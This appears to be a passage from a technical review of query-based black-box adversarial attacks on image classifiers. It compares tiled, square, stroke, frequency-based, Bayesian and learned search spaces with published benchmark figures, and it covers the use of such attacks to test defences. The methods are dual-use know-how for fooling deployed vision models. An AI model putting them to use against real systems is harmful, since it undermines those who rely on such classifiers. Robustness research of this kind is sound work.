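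On ImageNet, the search begins with eight blocks per side, or 192 unknowns. Each block is about 37 pixels wide on a 299-pixel picture. The next three sizes have 768, 3,072 and 12,288 unknowns. Each unknown needs at least one query, so the first three sizes take at least 4,032 queries. A budget of 10,000 therefore can't cover the fourth, whose blocks are about 5 pixels wide. The attack could in theory continue down to single pixels, but it never reaches that size.

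The attack rarely needs to refine the grid much. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05, half of the successes took no more than 237 queries, and at most 45 of those queries came after the first split. Blocks six times as wide as the tiles in the bandit attack were therefore almost enough for many images.

Small blocks matter more when the perturbation limit, ε, is small. At ε = 0.01, the parsimonious attack succeeded on 81.3% of the pictures, while white-box projected gradient descent succeeded on 99.5%. Nearly all the pictures therefore have an adversarial example within that limit, but the black-box attack failed to find many of them, either because its blocks were still too coarse or because it searched them badly.

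On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded on 48.0% of the pictures within 20,000 queries, compared with 38.6% for the bandit attack and 47.2% for white-box projected gradient descent with 20 steps. On the pictures where NES succeeded, the attack averaged 247 queries, compared with 520 for the bandit attack.

Moon, An and Song also tried starting with blocks of 64 and 128 pixels, and the success rate stayed high. They didn't run the attack without splitting, so the experiments don't show how much splitting helps.

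### SignHunter and its strips

SignHunter, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's attack, also changes every value by +ε or −ε and works on ever smaller groups. It starts with a set of signs, flips all of them, and keeps the flip unless the loss falls. It then does the same for the first half of the values, the second half, each quarter in turn, and so on down to single values. Each flip takes one query.

The groups are consecutive runs in the list of pixel values, not squares. If the list goes through the picture row by row and keeps each pixel's three colour values together, the first groups are horizontal bands. On a 299×299-pixel picture, the bands are about one row high after 511 queries. After 10,000 queries, they are strips one pixel high and about 11 pixels long.

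Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly write that SignHunter uses no prior knowledge about images. Whether this is true depends on the starting signs. Their text describes a random start, but their pseudocode suggests all +1s as an example. If the attack starts with all +1s, the values in a group keep the same sign until the group splits, so the perturbation is tiled in long strips. Running the attack with the pixel values shuffled would show whether it benefits from the agreement between neighbours.

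If the loss is nearly linear, SignHunter is guaranteed to do at least as well as the one-step sign attack after about 2D queries. For Inception v3, this means more than 536,000 queries, over 50 times the usual query limit, but most attacks succeed with far fewer. With ε = 0.0625, SignHunter raised the error rate of an Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples from several other networks from 26.7% to 40.6% after 20 queries and to 90.8% after 1,000.

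SignHunter is weaker under an ℓ2 limit because it always spreads the perturbation evenly over all the pixels. On ImageNet, the tiled bandit attack needed fewer queries than SignHunter to reach any success rate above about 35%.

### Squares anywhere in the picture

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do without the grid altogether. The ℓ∞ version of their attack is a random search:

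1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe is +ε or −ε at random in each colour channel.
2. Pick a square of the current size at a random position.
3. In each colour channel, set the whole square to +ε or −ε at random, replacing whatever was there.
4. Query the classifier. Keep the square if the loss improves, and otherwise restore the previous perturbation.

The search repeats steps 2 to 4 until the label changes or the queries run out. The squares first cover 5% of the picture, and the program halves their area at set points. On a 299-pixel picture with a budget of 10,000, the schedule is:

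| Until query | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the square in pixels | 67 | 47 | 33 | 24 | 17 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

A 33-pixel square can go in 71,289 positions, while a grid of 33-pixel tiles has only 81 whole tiles. Overlapping squares can also produce details smaller than the squares. In the earlier row of six pixels with gradient entries +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 and −1, three fixed tiles of two pixels gained only 4ε. If the attacker can put two-pixel segments anywhere, they can place +ε on pixels 1–2 and then 2–3, and −ε on pixels 4–5 and then 5–6. All six pixels then have the right sign, and the gain is 6ε. Free placement removes the grid's limit on attack strength, although producing fine detail this way takes extra queries.

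The starting size of the squares isn't critical. On ResNet-50, the attack averaged fewer than 140 queries for every starting area from 1.25% to 40% of the picture (squares with sides of 25 to 142 pixels). An attacker who has to use one tile size for the whole attack can't choose it as freely.

Moving the squares also works well when the perturbation limit is smaller. With ε = 4/255 (about 0.016), the attack succeeded on 94.6% of images against Inception v3. The parsimonious attack reached a similar rate, 95.9%, only with a limit almost twice as large (0.03).

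Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker can't strengthen one part of the perturbation without weakening another. The ℓ2 version picks two windows, sets the perturbation in one to zero and uses the freed norm in the other, where it adds a pattern with two peaks of opposite sign instead of a uniform square. At the usual limit of 5, it failed on 7.1% of images with Inception v3, compared with 9.8% for the tiled bandit attack. In targeted attacks, it failed more often than the bandit attack, at 33.5% compared with 24.5%.

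### Does the shape have to be a square?

Andriushchenko and colleagues argue for squares by counting the filter positions that fit inside the changed area. A convolutional filter responds most strongly to a change that covers all its input pixels. If the attacker can change 36 pixels and the filter is 3 × 3, a 6 × 6 square contains 4 × 4 = 16 filter positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 2 × 7 = 14, and a 3 × 12 rectangle contains 1 × 10 = 10. They prove that, for any number of changed pixels, a square or the shape closest to one contains the most positions.

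The argument explains why scattered pixels do badly, but it is less convincing as a reason to prefer squares to rectangles. At the sizes the attack starts with, both shapes contain nearly the same number of filter positions. For a 3 × 3 filter, a 50 × 50 square contains 2,304 and a 25 × 100 rectangle contains 2,254. Even for the 7 × 7 filters in the first layer of ResNet-50, the rectangle contains only 8% fewer than the square.

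The count also does not explain why all the pixels in a square should change in the same direction. The paper justifies this by the agreement between neighbouring gradient values, which tiled attacks also rely on.

Free placement doesn't help if the gradient is a fine checkerboard, which still sums to zero over every 2 × 2 square. (The paper gives this example with the formula (−1)^(kl), which doesn't sum to zero. The exponent should be k + l.) Because of such cases, the paper's convergence proof covers only a variant that draws a separate sign for each pixel, which needs about twice as many queries.

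The ablation study tested each version of the attack against ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05 on the same 1,000 images. Every version succeeded on every image, so the averages are directly comparable.

| Shape of each change | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | One per pixel and channel | Random pixels | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | One per pixel and channel | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
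| Scattered pixels | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per pixel and channel | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random pixels | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

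Squares needed less than a quarter of the queries that scattered pixels did, 73 against 339. Rectangles came much closer, with 93. The difference of 20 queries is larger than chance, since the average varied by only about 2 between runs with different random seeds. But it reflects uneven areas as well as shape. The program multiplied each side of the square by a separate random number, which kept the average area the same, but about half of the rectangles covered less than 40% of the square's area. Rectangles with a fixed area would be a fairer test of shape.

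### Comparison with tiled attacks

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on three convolutional networks at ε = 0.05 with a budget of 10,000 queries. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3, failures | Inception v3, average | ResNet-50, failures | ResNet-50, average | VGG-16, failures | VGG-16, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, tiled | 3.4% | 957 | 1.4% | 727 | 2.0% | 394 |
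| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | – | – | – | – |
| Full CMA-ES, tiled | 0.8% | 630 | 0.0% | 270 | 0.1% | 219 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 0.1% | 129 | 0.3% | 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 0.0% | 73 | 0.0% | 31 |

Square Attack used the fewest queries on average on every network, and it had the fewest failures or tied for the fewest. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, Square Attack averaged about 226 queries on Inception v3, while full CMA-ES averaged 705. In targeted attacks on the same network, neither method failed, and Square Attack averaged 4,584 queries compared with 6,662 for full CMA-ES.

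Part of the untargeted gap comes from the loss function. Square Attack used the margin loss, while the CMA-ES results from Meunier and colleagues used cross-entropy. With the margin loss, full CMA-ES averaged 548 queries over all the images, which lowers the ratio from about 3.1 to 2.4.

SignHunter also did better than the parsimonious attack on Inception v3, although SignHunter's groups are strips and the parsimonious attack uses squares. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe both attacks as working on a coarse grid, but only the parsimonious attack does. SignHunter probably did better because it can use the result of each query immediately, while the parsimonious attack first measures a whole batch of blocks.

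The bandit results in the table are better than those in *Prior Convictions* because Andriushchenko and colleagues found and fixed a bug in the published code. The code selected the test pictures without standardising their pixel values, although the networks had been trained on standardised pictures. After the fix, the failure rate on VGG-16 fell from 8.4% to 2.0% under ℓ∞ and from 17.2% to 10.2% under ℓ2, so the bug probably caused many of the attack's surprising failures on that network.

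### Where the gain comes from

Square Attack differs from an attack on fixed tiles in at least three ways. It can place its squares anywhere in the image, it starts from stripes, and it changes one small area at a time, keeping each change only if the loss improves.

The stripes mainly help on easy pictures. On ResNet-50 they lowered the median from 26 queries to 11, but the average only from 91 to 73. On VGG-16 the median for the full attack was 1 query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures.

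The acceptance rule seems to matter a great deal. The version with scattered pixels, independent signs and a random start has no squares, stripes or tiles, yet it averaged 393 queries on ResNet-50 and never failed, while the tiled bandit attack averaged 727 and failed on 1.4% of the images. Trying full-strength changes and keeping the ones that help can therefore beat gradient estimation on tiles without using any knowledge of images. Adding squares and a shared sign for each channel cut the average to 91 queries.

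No row of the ablation keeps the squares on a grid, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from free placement and how much from changing neighbouring pixels together. The Cauchy (1+1) strategy of Meunier and colleagues is a rough comparison, since it uses nearly the same acceptance rule. With the margin loss and 50 fixed tiles per side, it averaged 463 queries over all the pictures on Inception v3, compared with 226 for Square Attack. But the Cauchy strategy also changes all the tiles at once and has no stripes, so free placement accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

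Roith and colleagues tested squares in two ways with consensus-based optimisation, which moves a group of candidates towards their weighted average. In the first test, each candidate consisted of 50 squares on top of fixed vertical stripes. The search could change each square's position and side length, a total of 150 unknowns, but the colours were random and stayed fixed. In the second, each candidate was a full-size perturbation, and random squares replaced the usual Gaussian noise, with sizes that followed the schedule of Square Attack. The table also includes the same method applied to tiles. The averages in the table cover all pictures and count each failure as 10,000 queries. The last row is calculated from the published results.

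| Search on | Inception v3, failures | Inception v3, average | ResNet-50, average | VGG-16, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 adjustable squares | 20.9% | 2,388 | 1,214 | 624 |
| Fixed tiles, 50 per side | 1.5% | 561 | 259 | 144 |
| Random square updates | 1.2% | 344 | 96 | 40 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 226 | 73 | 31 |

The 50 adjustable squares did far worse than the tiles, although they could go anywhere and had a fiftieth as many unknowns. Free placement and few unknowns are therefore not enough to make an attack effective. NES did even worse than consensus-based optimisation on these squares, failing on 29.6% of the pictures when attacking Inception v3.

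Two details of the set-up probably contributed. First, the program adds the squares to the stripes and then clips the sum, so a +ε square over a −ε stripe leaves no perturbation. Square Attack instead overwrites the stripes, so every pixel stays at full strength. The second detail particularly affects NES, whose default step moves a square by only about a fifth of a pixel. In any one query, most edges therefore stay on the same pixels, and the score contains no information about moving them.

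Random square updates needed 39% fewer queries than tiles on Inception v3, 63% fewer on ResNet-50 and 72% fewer on VGG-16. This is the closest available comparison between a fixed grid and random squares, since both versions use the same family of optimiser and the same loss. However, the version with random squares also started from stripes, used 10 candidates instead of 50 and gave the best candidates more weight.

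Square Attack was still more efficient, perhaps because averaging candidates weakens the perturbation, as it may do in targeted attacks on tiles. Roith and colleagues found that giving the best candidate more weight made the squares stand out more and improved the loss. But averaging did help in a test on 50 pictures, where the attack needed fewer queries when the candidates moved towards their average than when each wandered independently.

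One could measure the effect of free placement directly by rounding each square's position in Square Attack to a multiple of the current side length and leaving everything else unchanged.

### Testing defences

Researchers also use Square Attack to check whether a defence works. Some defences make the loss gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. White-box attacks then fail, so the network looks robust. Square Attack can still make progress because it only compares scores.

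Andriushchenko and colleagues give several examples. One defence averages the network's outputs over random points around the picture. Projected gradient descent left its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 88.4%, but Square Attack reduced it to 15.8%. On ImageNet the figures were 76.1% and 0.4%. Another example is an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks but tested under an ℓ2 limit of 2.5. Projected gradient descent with 100 random restarts left its accuracy at 36.0%, and a single run of Square Attack left it at 2.4%. SignHunter, which is also a black-box attack, left it at 94.9%, so black-box attacks can overestimate robustness too.

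Croce and Hein later included Square Attack in AutoAttack, a set of attacks that need no tuning for each new model. Square Attack did better than the white-box attacks in the set on all nine MNIST models they evaluated.

Difficult networks can require far more queries than ordinary ones. Square Attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained MNIST network to 88.25%, close to the best white-box result of 88.13%, but it used 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. In 2026, Roith and colleagues attacked the same network using consensus-based optimisation with the same total budget and reduced its accuracy to 88.53%.

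### From squares to strokes

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses movable shapes for a different kind of attack. It paints opaque rectangles at any angle on the picture, so the result looks scratched. The rectangles should cover only about 1% or 2% of the picture, but the attack has no ℓ∞ limit.

The program adds one stroke at a time, choosing the best of 25 random combinations of position, angle and colour. Once the coverage reaches the threshold, it removes one stroke at a time and tries 25 replacements. With strokes of 18 × 2 pixels and a 1% threshold, this second phase raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 84.6%. Part of the increase may come from the extra queries, because the version without replacements stopped when it reached the threshold.

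An 18 × 2 stroke has the same area as a 6 × 6 square, 36 pixels, but no 3 × 3 filter fits inside it. By the filter-counting argument, the square should work better. At the 2% threshold, it did worse:

| Shape | ResNet-50, success | ResNet-50, average | ViT-B/16, success | ViT-B/16, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, 18 × 2 | 99.4% | 799 | 96.8% | 1,067 |
| Square, 6 × 6 | 93.0% | 1,485 | 96.0% | 1,151 |
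| Circle, 6.8 wide | 96.8% | 742 | 96.6% | 744 |
| Ellipse, 9.6 × 4.8 | 95.6% | 890 | 97.4% | 717 |

(The averages count each failure as 10,000 queries.)

The results don't show that long shapes are better in general. The circle needed half as many queries as the square on ResNet-50, though the two are almost the same size and shape. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both the circle and the ellipse beat the long rectangle. Unlike a faint tint, an opaque mark can hide part of an object or create a false edge, so the best shape for one may not be the best for the other. Gupta and colleagues didn't compare their attack with Square Attack.

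The STROKE paper compares its attack with Patch-RS, a random search for a single patch from some of the researchers behind Square Attack. On ResNet-50 with a 2% threshold, STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of the pictures with an average of 796 queries, and Patch-RS on 92.4% with 1,557. But the two attacks have different limits. STROKE stops adding strokes when average coverage over all the pictures, including those already solved, reaches 2%. If nine tenths of the pictures are solved at a coverage of 0.5%, the others can reach 15.5% before the average gets to 2%, unless a separate cap on the number of strokes stops them first. The hardest pictures may therefore have much more of their area covered than Patch-RS allows.

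STROKE also succeeded against two other transformers, on 98.4% of the pictures for Swin-B and 99.8% for DeiT-B. Movable shapes can thus fool transformers when the marks are opaque. In their ImageNet tests of Square Attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues used only convolutional networks.

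## Smooth, frequency-based and learned search spaces

Squares and tiles change every pixel in a patch by the same amount, which leaves sharp edges in the perturbation. An attacker can also build a full-size perturbation from a few unknowns by using gradual transitions, low-frequency waves or patterns learned from data. Most of these methods are linear, meaning that the perturbation is a sum of fixed patterns, each multiplied by its own unknown. Tiled attacks have the same form, with the tiles as the patterns.

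The formula for the gain from tiling extends to any linear map with n perpendicular patterns of equal length. Let c be the cosine similarity between the gradient g and the closest perturbation that the patterns can form. With q random directions, and q well below n, the estimate's similarity to g is about

c · √(q/n)

For a given number of unknowns, the best map for estimating a gradient is therefore the one with the highest c. The maps differ in what they assume about the gradient, in the data they need and in how the attacker keeps the perturbation within the limit:

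| Map | Works well if | Data needed | ℓ∞ limit | ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (tiles) | Neighbouring gradient values agree | None | Clip the tile values to ±ε | Divide by the tile length k |
| Random groups of pixels | Distant gradient values agree | None | Clip the group values to ±ε | Divide by the square root of the group size |
| Bilinear interpolation | The gradient changes gradually | None | Clip the unknowns to ±ε, though many pixels then change by less | Measure the finished perturbation |
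| Low-frequency cosine waves | Broad waves make up much of the gradient | None | Check the finished perturbation | Length stays the same |
| Principal components | The gradient resembles those of other pictures and networks | Pictures and a network of the attacker's own | Check the finished perturbation | Length stays the same |
| Autoencoder | The decoder can produce patterns like the gradient | Pictures, and in some attacks a network | Check the finished perturbation | Measure the finished perturbation |

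Tiles have to consist of neighbours because the gain in similarity depends on the correlation between the grouped gradient values. If m randomly chosen pixel values share one unknown, the gain is √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), as for a tile, but ρ is the average correlation between random pairs of gradient values, which is practically zero. The gain is therefore about 1. Random groups reduce the work of an optimiser such as CMA-ES, but they don't make a query more informative.

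At the other extreme, the attacker computes principal components from the gradients of many pictures on a network they own. No other linear map with the same number of unknowns captures more of those gradients, but the components may not capture the gradients of the target network.

### Three maps on one row of pixels

The example is a row of eight pixels with four unknowns, +1, +1, −1 and −1. Copying gives each value to two pixels. Linear interpolation, the one-dimensional version of bilinear interpolation, gives each pixel a 3 to 1 blend of the two nearest values, except that the two end pixels keep the end values. For the cosine map, the four unknowns are instead the strengths of a constant, half a wave, a full wave and one and a half waves across the row. The last line of the table is the closest these four terms can come to the tiled row.

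| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Interpolated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Four cosine terms | 0.88 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.15 | −1.15 | −0.88 |

A sum of slow waves can't jump from 1 to −1 between two pixels, so reproducing that edge exactly also requires faster waves. The four fastest of the eight cosine terms account for 7.8% of the squared length in the tiled row, 0.5% in the interpolated row and none in the last row.

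The row of cosine terms overshoots to 1.15, so under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker must shrink or clip it. Interpolation never overshoots, because every pixel is a weighted average of the unknowns, but it can leave much of the allowance unused. If the unknowns alternate between +1 and −1, the six inner pixels change by only 0.5. The ℓ2 length after interpolation also depends on the pattern. The unknowns +1, +1, −1, −1 and +1, −1, +1, −1 both have length 2, but the first set becomes a row of length 2.55 and the second a row of length 1.87.

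Under an ℓ∞ limit, a tiled perturbation can be better than a smooth one even when the gradient is smooth. Suppose the gradient is half a cosine wave, falling from 0.98 at the first pixel to −0.98 at the last. The best ℓ∞ perturbation is ε times the sign of the gradient, so it is +ε across the first half of the row and −ε across the second. This is the tiled row, with its sharp edge in the middle.

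| Map with four unknowns | Largest rise in loss under ℓ∞ | Share of the best possible rise under ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 5.13ε | 98% |
| Interpolation | 4.93ε | 100% |
| Cosine terms | 4.65ε | 100% |

Tiles do so well here because the gradient changes sign at a tile border. If a tile lay across the sign change, the rise would be 4.74ε. An attacker who interpolates can recover the lost strength by using only the signs of the interpolated perturbation, but this makes the map nonlinear. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient itself, so smooth maps work better if the gradient is smooth.

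### Resizing in ZOO and AutoZOOM

Searching a small array and enlarging it predates tiling. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) attacked Inception v3 by minimising the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation plus a weighted loss. It measures the gradient one unknown at a time, with two queries for each, so a single pass over all the pixel values would take 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues therefore searched over 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values and enlarged them by bilinear interpolation, which reduces a pass to 6,144 queries. They mention the cosine transform as an alternative to interpolation.

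When the loss stops improving, ZOO enlarges the array to 64 × 64 × 3 and continues from there, much as the parsimonious attack splits its blocks. It also concentrates on the parts of the picture where earlier changes were largest. In a targeted attack on a picture of a bagel, the search over 3,072 values failed, but ZOO used the resulting perturbation to choose which of the 12,288 values in the larger array to measure first.

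Even with fewer unknowns, this way of measuring takes many queries. Roith and colleagues cite a later re-run of ZOO on Inception v3, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, that failed on only 1.1% of the images but averaged 16,800 queries.

In *AutoZOOM*, Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) replaced measurements of single unknowns with measurements along random directions. Each step uses one random direction until the attack first succeeds, and later steps average over several to make the perturbation smaller. They justify the gradient estimate with a bound on its squared error, but with few directions the bound is about four times the squared length of the gradient. An estimate of zero would have a quarter of that error, so the bound can't explain why one direction per step is enough. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the gradient is a better guide, because the small components along the gradient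 add up over many steps.

AutoZOOM produces a full-size perturbation either by bilinear enlargement or with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses a picture to a short list of numbers and the decoder rebuilds the picture from it. The attacker trains both networks on unlabelled pictures, without any queries, and then searches over the decoder's inputs. Tu and colleagues chose a decoder trained on pictures because successful perturbations can faintly resemble the target class. This differs from assuming that neighbouring gradient values agree, and it is more plausible for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones.

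AutoZOOM needed fewer queries with the autoencoder than with bilinear enlargement. Compared with standard ZOO, it reduced the average number of queries by at least 93% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AutoZOOM also estimates the gradient differently from ZOO, so the map from the smaller search space to the image accounts for only part of the reduction.

### Low-frequency cosine waves

The discrete cosine transform represents each colour channel as a sum of two-dimensional cosine waves. Roith and colleagues kept the 28 lowest frequencies in each direction, which gives 3 × 28² = 2,352 unknowns, as many as a grid of 8 × 8-pixel tiles on a 224 × 224-pixel picture. The transform preserves ℓ2 length, so limiting the vector of unknowns to length 3 also limits the perturbation to length 3. Clipping to the valid pixel range cannot lengthen it.

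They used the same optimisers as in their tiled attacks. These are the untargeted results on ImageNet, where the averages include failed attacks:

| Optimiser | Success, Inception v3 | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, VGG-16 | Average queries, Inception v3 | Average queries, ResNet-50 | Average queries, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 68.7% | 91.8% | 96.4% | 5,443 | 3,320 | 2,613 |
| Consensus, Gaussian noise | 19.6% | 33.7% | 38.8% | 8,243 | 6,947 | 6,510 |
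| Consensus, noise in one cosine term at a time | 59.1% | 77.0% | 84.4% | 4,757 | 3,101 | 2,268 |

On Inception v3, changing one cosine term at a time instead of all of them tripled the success rate of consensus-based optimisation. Roith and colleagues conclude that even this version does worse than NES. This version did have a lower success rate, but it averaged fewer queries than NES over all the pictures on all three networks, so it must solve the easy pictures much faster.

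The results can't show whether cosine waves are better or worse than tiles, because the two kinds of attack had different perturbation limits. Against Inception v3, NES failed on 31.3% of the images with cosine waves and on 1.6% with tiles. But the tiled attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, which on a 224×224 image allows an ℓ2 length of up to 19.4, more than six times the limit for the cosine attacks.

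The idea of changing one cosine term at a time comes from SimBA-DCT, an attack by Guo and colleagues. As Roith and colleagues describe it, SimBA-DCT picks a random cosine wave and adds it with a small strength τ. If the loss doesn't improve, the attack tries −τ, and if that doesn't help, it leaves the wave out. Each step takes one or two queries. The waves are perpendicular, so after T accepted changes to different waves the perturbation has length τ√T. With τ = 0.2, 225 accepted changes give a length of 3.

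Guo and colleagues reported that SimBA-DCT had a success rate of 97.8% on Inception v3, with an average of 1,283 queries and an average perturbation length of 3.1. When Roith and colleagues ran the published code, they got a success rate of 86.9%, an average of 2,112 queries for successful attacks and an average length of 4.6. They suspect that the set-up differed, perhaps in the choice of images. The re-run still succeeded more often than NES, but its perturbations were about 50% longer than the NES limit, which gives SimBA-DCT an advantage in the comparison.

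On CIFAR-10, NES succeeded on every image with an average of 314 queries. Consensus-based optimisation succeeded on 99.8% of images with an average of 193 queries, including failed attacks. SimBA-DCT also succeeded on every image and needed an average of 353 queries, but its perturbations were smaller, with an average length of 2.2 compared with 3.0 for NES.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the measured losses. The model predicts the loss at untested points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The program uses both to choose the next query. This makes good use of a few hundred queries, but the model becomes unreliable when there are many unknowns, because the measured points cover so little of the space. Attackers therefore have a strong reason to reduce the number of unknowns before using it on large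 images.

By contrast, *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) uses the model only near the current perturbation. A Gaussian process for the loss also gives an estimate of the gradient and its uncertainty. GRAPE first makes five queries chosen to reduce that uncertainty, then takes up to 30 steps. Each step follows the direction with the largest expected fall in the objective, which the attack minimises, assuming that the objective falls at all. An earlier method chose the direction most likely to lead downhill, which can favour tiny improvements. For example, if the estimated slope is −2 ± 1 in one direction and −0.2 ± 0.1 in another, both lead downhill with a probability of 97.7%, but the expected fall is ten times as large in the first.

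GRAPE needed an average of 216 queries on MNIST and 341 on CIFAR-10. TuRBO, a Bayesian method that searches within a region of adjustable size, needed 1,143 on MNIST and 1,239 on CIFAR-10, while random search needed 1,971 and 3,222. The perturbation limits were generous, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit is four times the one used in most of the ImageNet attacks.

Much of GRAPE's success also comes from the small size of the pictures. Suwandi and Yin searched over 784 unknowns on MNIST and 1,024 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values, so the attack presumably changes all three colour channels of a pixel together. If all 341 queries measured a single gradient with 1,024 entries, the estimate's expected similarity to it would be √(341/1,024), or 0.58. For the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel picture, it would be 0.05. With a grid of 7,500 tile values, the expected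 similarity to the tiled gradient would be 0.21, so GRAPE would probably need tiles or another small search space on ImageNet.

GRAPE's model also does not use the layout of the picture. Before the first query, it treats the gradient values at neighbouring pixels as unrelated. Tiles would add the missing relation, and so would a model in which neighbouring values are correlated, such as the one Sahu and colleagues fitted.

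### Learning the search space from gradients

Liu and colleagues trained an autoencoder on gradients instead of pictures, using the same 9,000 pictures and DenseNet-121 as in their test of principal components. They multiplied each gradient by a map of the picture regions that mattered most for the network's decision, and trained the autoencoder to rebuild both the original and the weighted gradients. To attack another network, they pass a short list of random numbers through the decoder and use the result as a search direction.

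This works with any attack that draws random directions. Liu and colleagues added it to the bandit attack and to three attacks that use only predicted labels, and measured the median ℓ2 length of the smallest successful perturbation. The results below use Grad-CAM to find the important regions. The three other methods they tried gave similar results.

| Attack and target | Original attack | With learned directions |
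|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| HopSkipJump, EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| HopSkipJump, ResNet-50, bird species | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| HopSkipJump, ResNet-34, car models | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Sign-Opt, vision transformer, ImageNet | 5.57 | 1.71 |
| RamBoAttack, vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.88 | 1.10 |
| Bandit, ImageNet | 10.55 | 4.00 |

The training pictures don't have to resemble the target classifier's. Against a bird classifier trained without any ImageNet data, gradients from ImageNet pictures reduced the median length from 1.81 to 0.58, and gradients from pictures of faces reduced it to 0.75. Using only 1,000 ImageNet pictures still reduced it to 0.72. The patterns the autoencoder learns must therefore be common to many pictures and networks, as the agreement between neighbouring gradient values seems to be.

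The bandit result is especially relevant because the original bandit attack already used tiles, but the baseline looks weak. In *Prior Convictions*, the tiled bandit attack succeeded on 84.5% of images on Inception v3 with an ℓ2 limit of 5, so the median perturbation length it needed there was at most 5. The target networks differ, and Liu and colleagues ran the published code with default settings, which may suit their targets badly. The fall from 10.55 to 4.00 is therefore poor evidence that learned directions beat well-tuned tiles.

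Principal components of the same gradients barely helped, perhaps because Liu and colleagues kept 9,024 components from only 9,000 pictures. If each picture supplied one gradient, the components span every direction in the data, including the noise, so the method filtered nothing out. By the formula c√(q/n), a reduced space gives no gain if it captures only n/D of the gradient's squared length, here about 6%. A few hundred components might have done better.

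The paper's theoretical argument doesn't explain the results. It shows that the smallest perturbation for a given picture lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are labels (1,000 for ImageNet). But that space depends on the picture and on the target's gradients, which the attacker doesn't know. The argument would also apply to a network whose gradients look like pure noise.

Liu and colleagues also rebuilt white-box perturbations from the strongest 20% of each perturbation's column-and-row patterns. The median length of a successful perturbation rose only from 2.27 to 2.44. However, 20% is still 45 patterns per colour channel. Describing them takes about 54,000 unknowns in total, seven times as many as a grid with 50 tiles per side.

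### Attacks that see only the label

An attacker who sees only labels usually starts from a misclassified image and shrinks the perturbation while keeping the image misclassified. HopSkipJump, for example, averages the results of small random steps at the border between two labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the border. The original version samples these steps over all pixel values.

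Several attacks reduce the search space. QEBA, by Li and colleagues, restricts the steps to a resized space, a frequency space or principal components. Dong and colleagues' attack on face recognition enlarges a small array by bilinear interpolation. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RayS as working on blocks of pixels and progressively subdividing them. By that description, RayS is the closest of these attacks to tiling. Roith and colleagues report that Shukla and colleagues used a Fourier basis.

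The most direct comparison between tiles and a smooth map also comes from this setting. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, by Duwe, Münz and Hoos, introduces DACES, an attack built on the diagonal form of CMA-ES. Each round produces 23 candidates, which the program ranks by ℓ2 length, with a large penalty for any that the classifier still labels correctly. At first, the classifier may label all of them correctly, so the program increases the step size until one is misclassified. It then tests only the shortest candidate until that one is classified correctly again, which saves enough queries to run 80% more rounds on the same budget.

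Duwe and colleagues ran DACES with copied tiles and with bilinear interpolation on 200 ImageNet pictures per network, with 30,000 queries per picture. They recorded the area under the curve of perturbation length against queries, for which lower is better. The table gives it in thousands:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Average of seven networks |
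|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES, tiles | 108 | 90 | 214 | 170 | 146 |
| DACES, bilinear | 122 | 118 | 222 | 221 | 172 |
| HopSkipJump | 123 | 85 | 218 | 244 | 186 |
| CGBA | 378 | 79 | 103 | 287 | 304 |
| Triangle Attack | 191 | 162 | 381 | 306 | 257 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES, bilinear | 214 | 161 | 380 | 331 | 255 |

Tiles beat bilinear interpolation on all seven networks, by 15% on average. The margin was 23–24% on VGG-16 and the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but only 3% on the vision transformer. The tiles' advantage is surprising under an ℓ2 limit, where a smooth perturbation should do better if the gradient is smooth.

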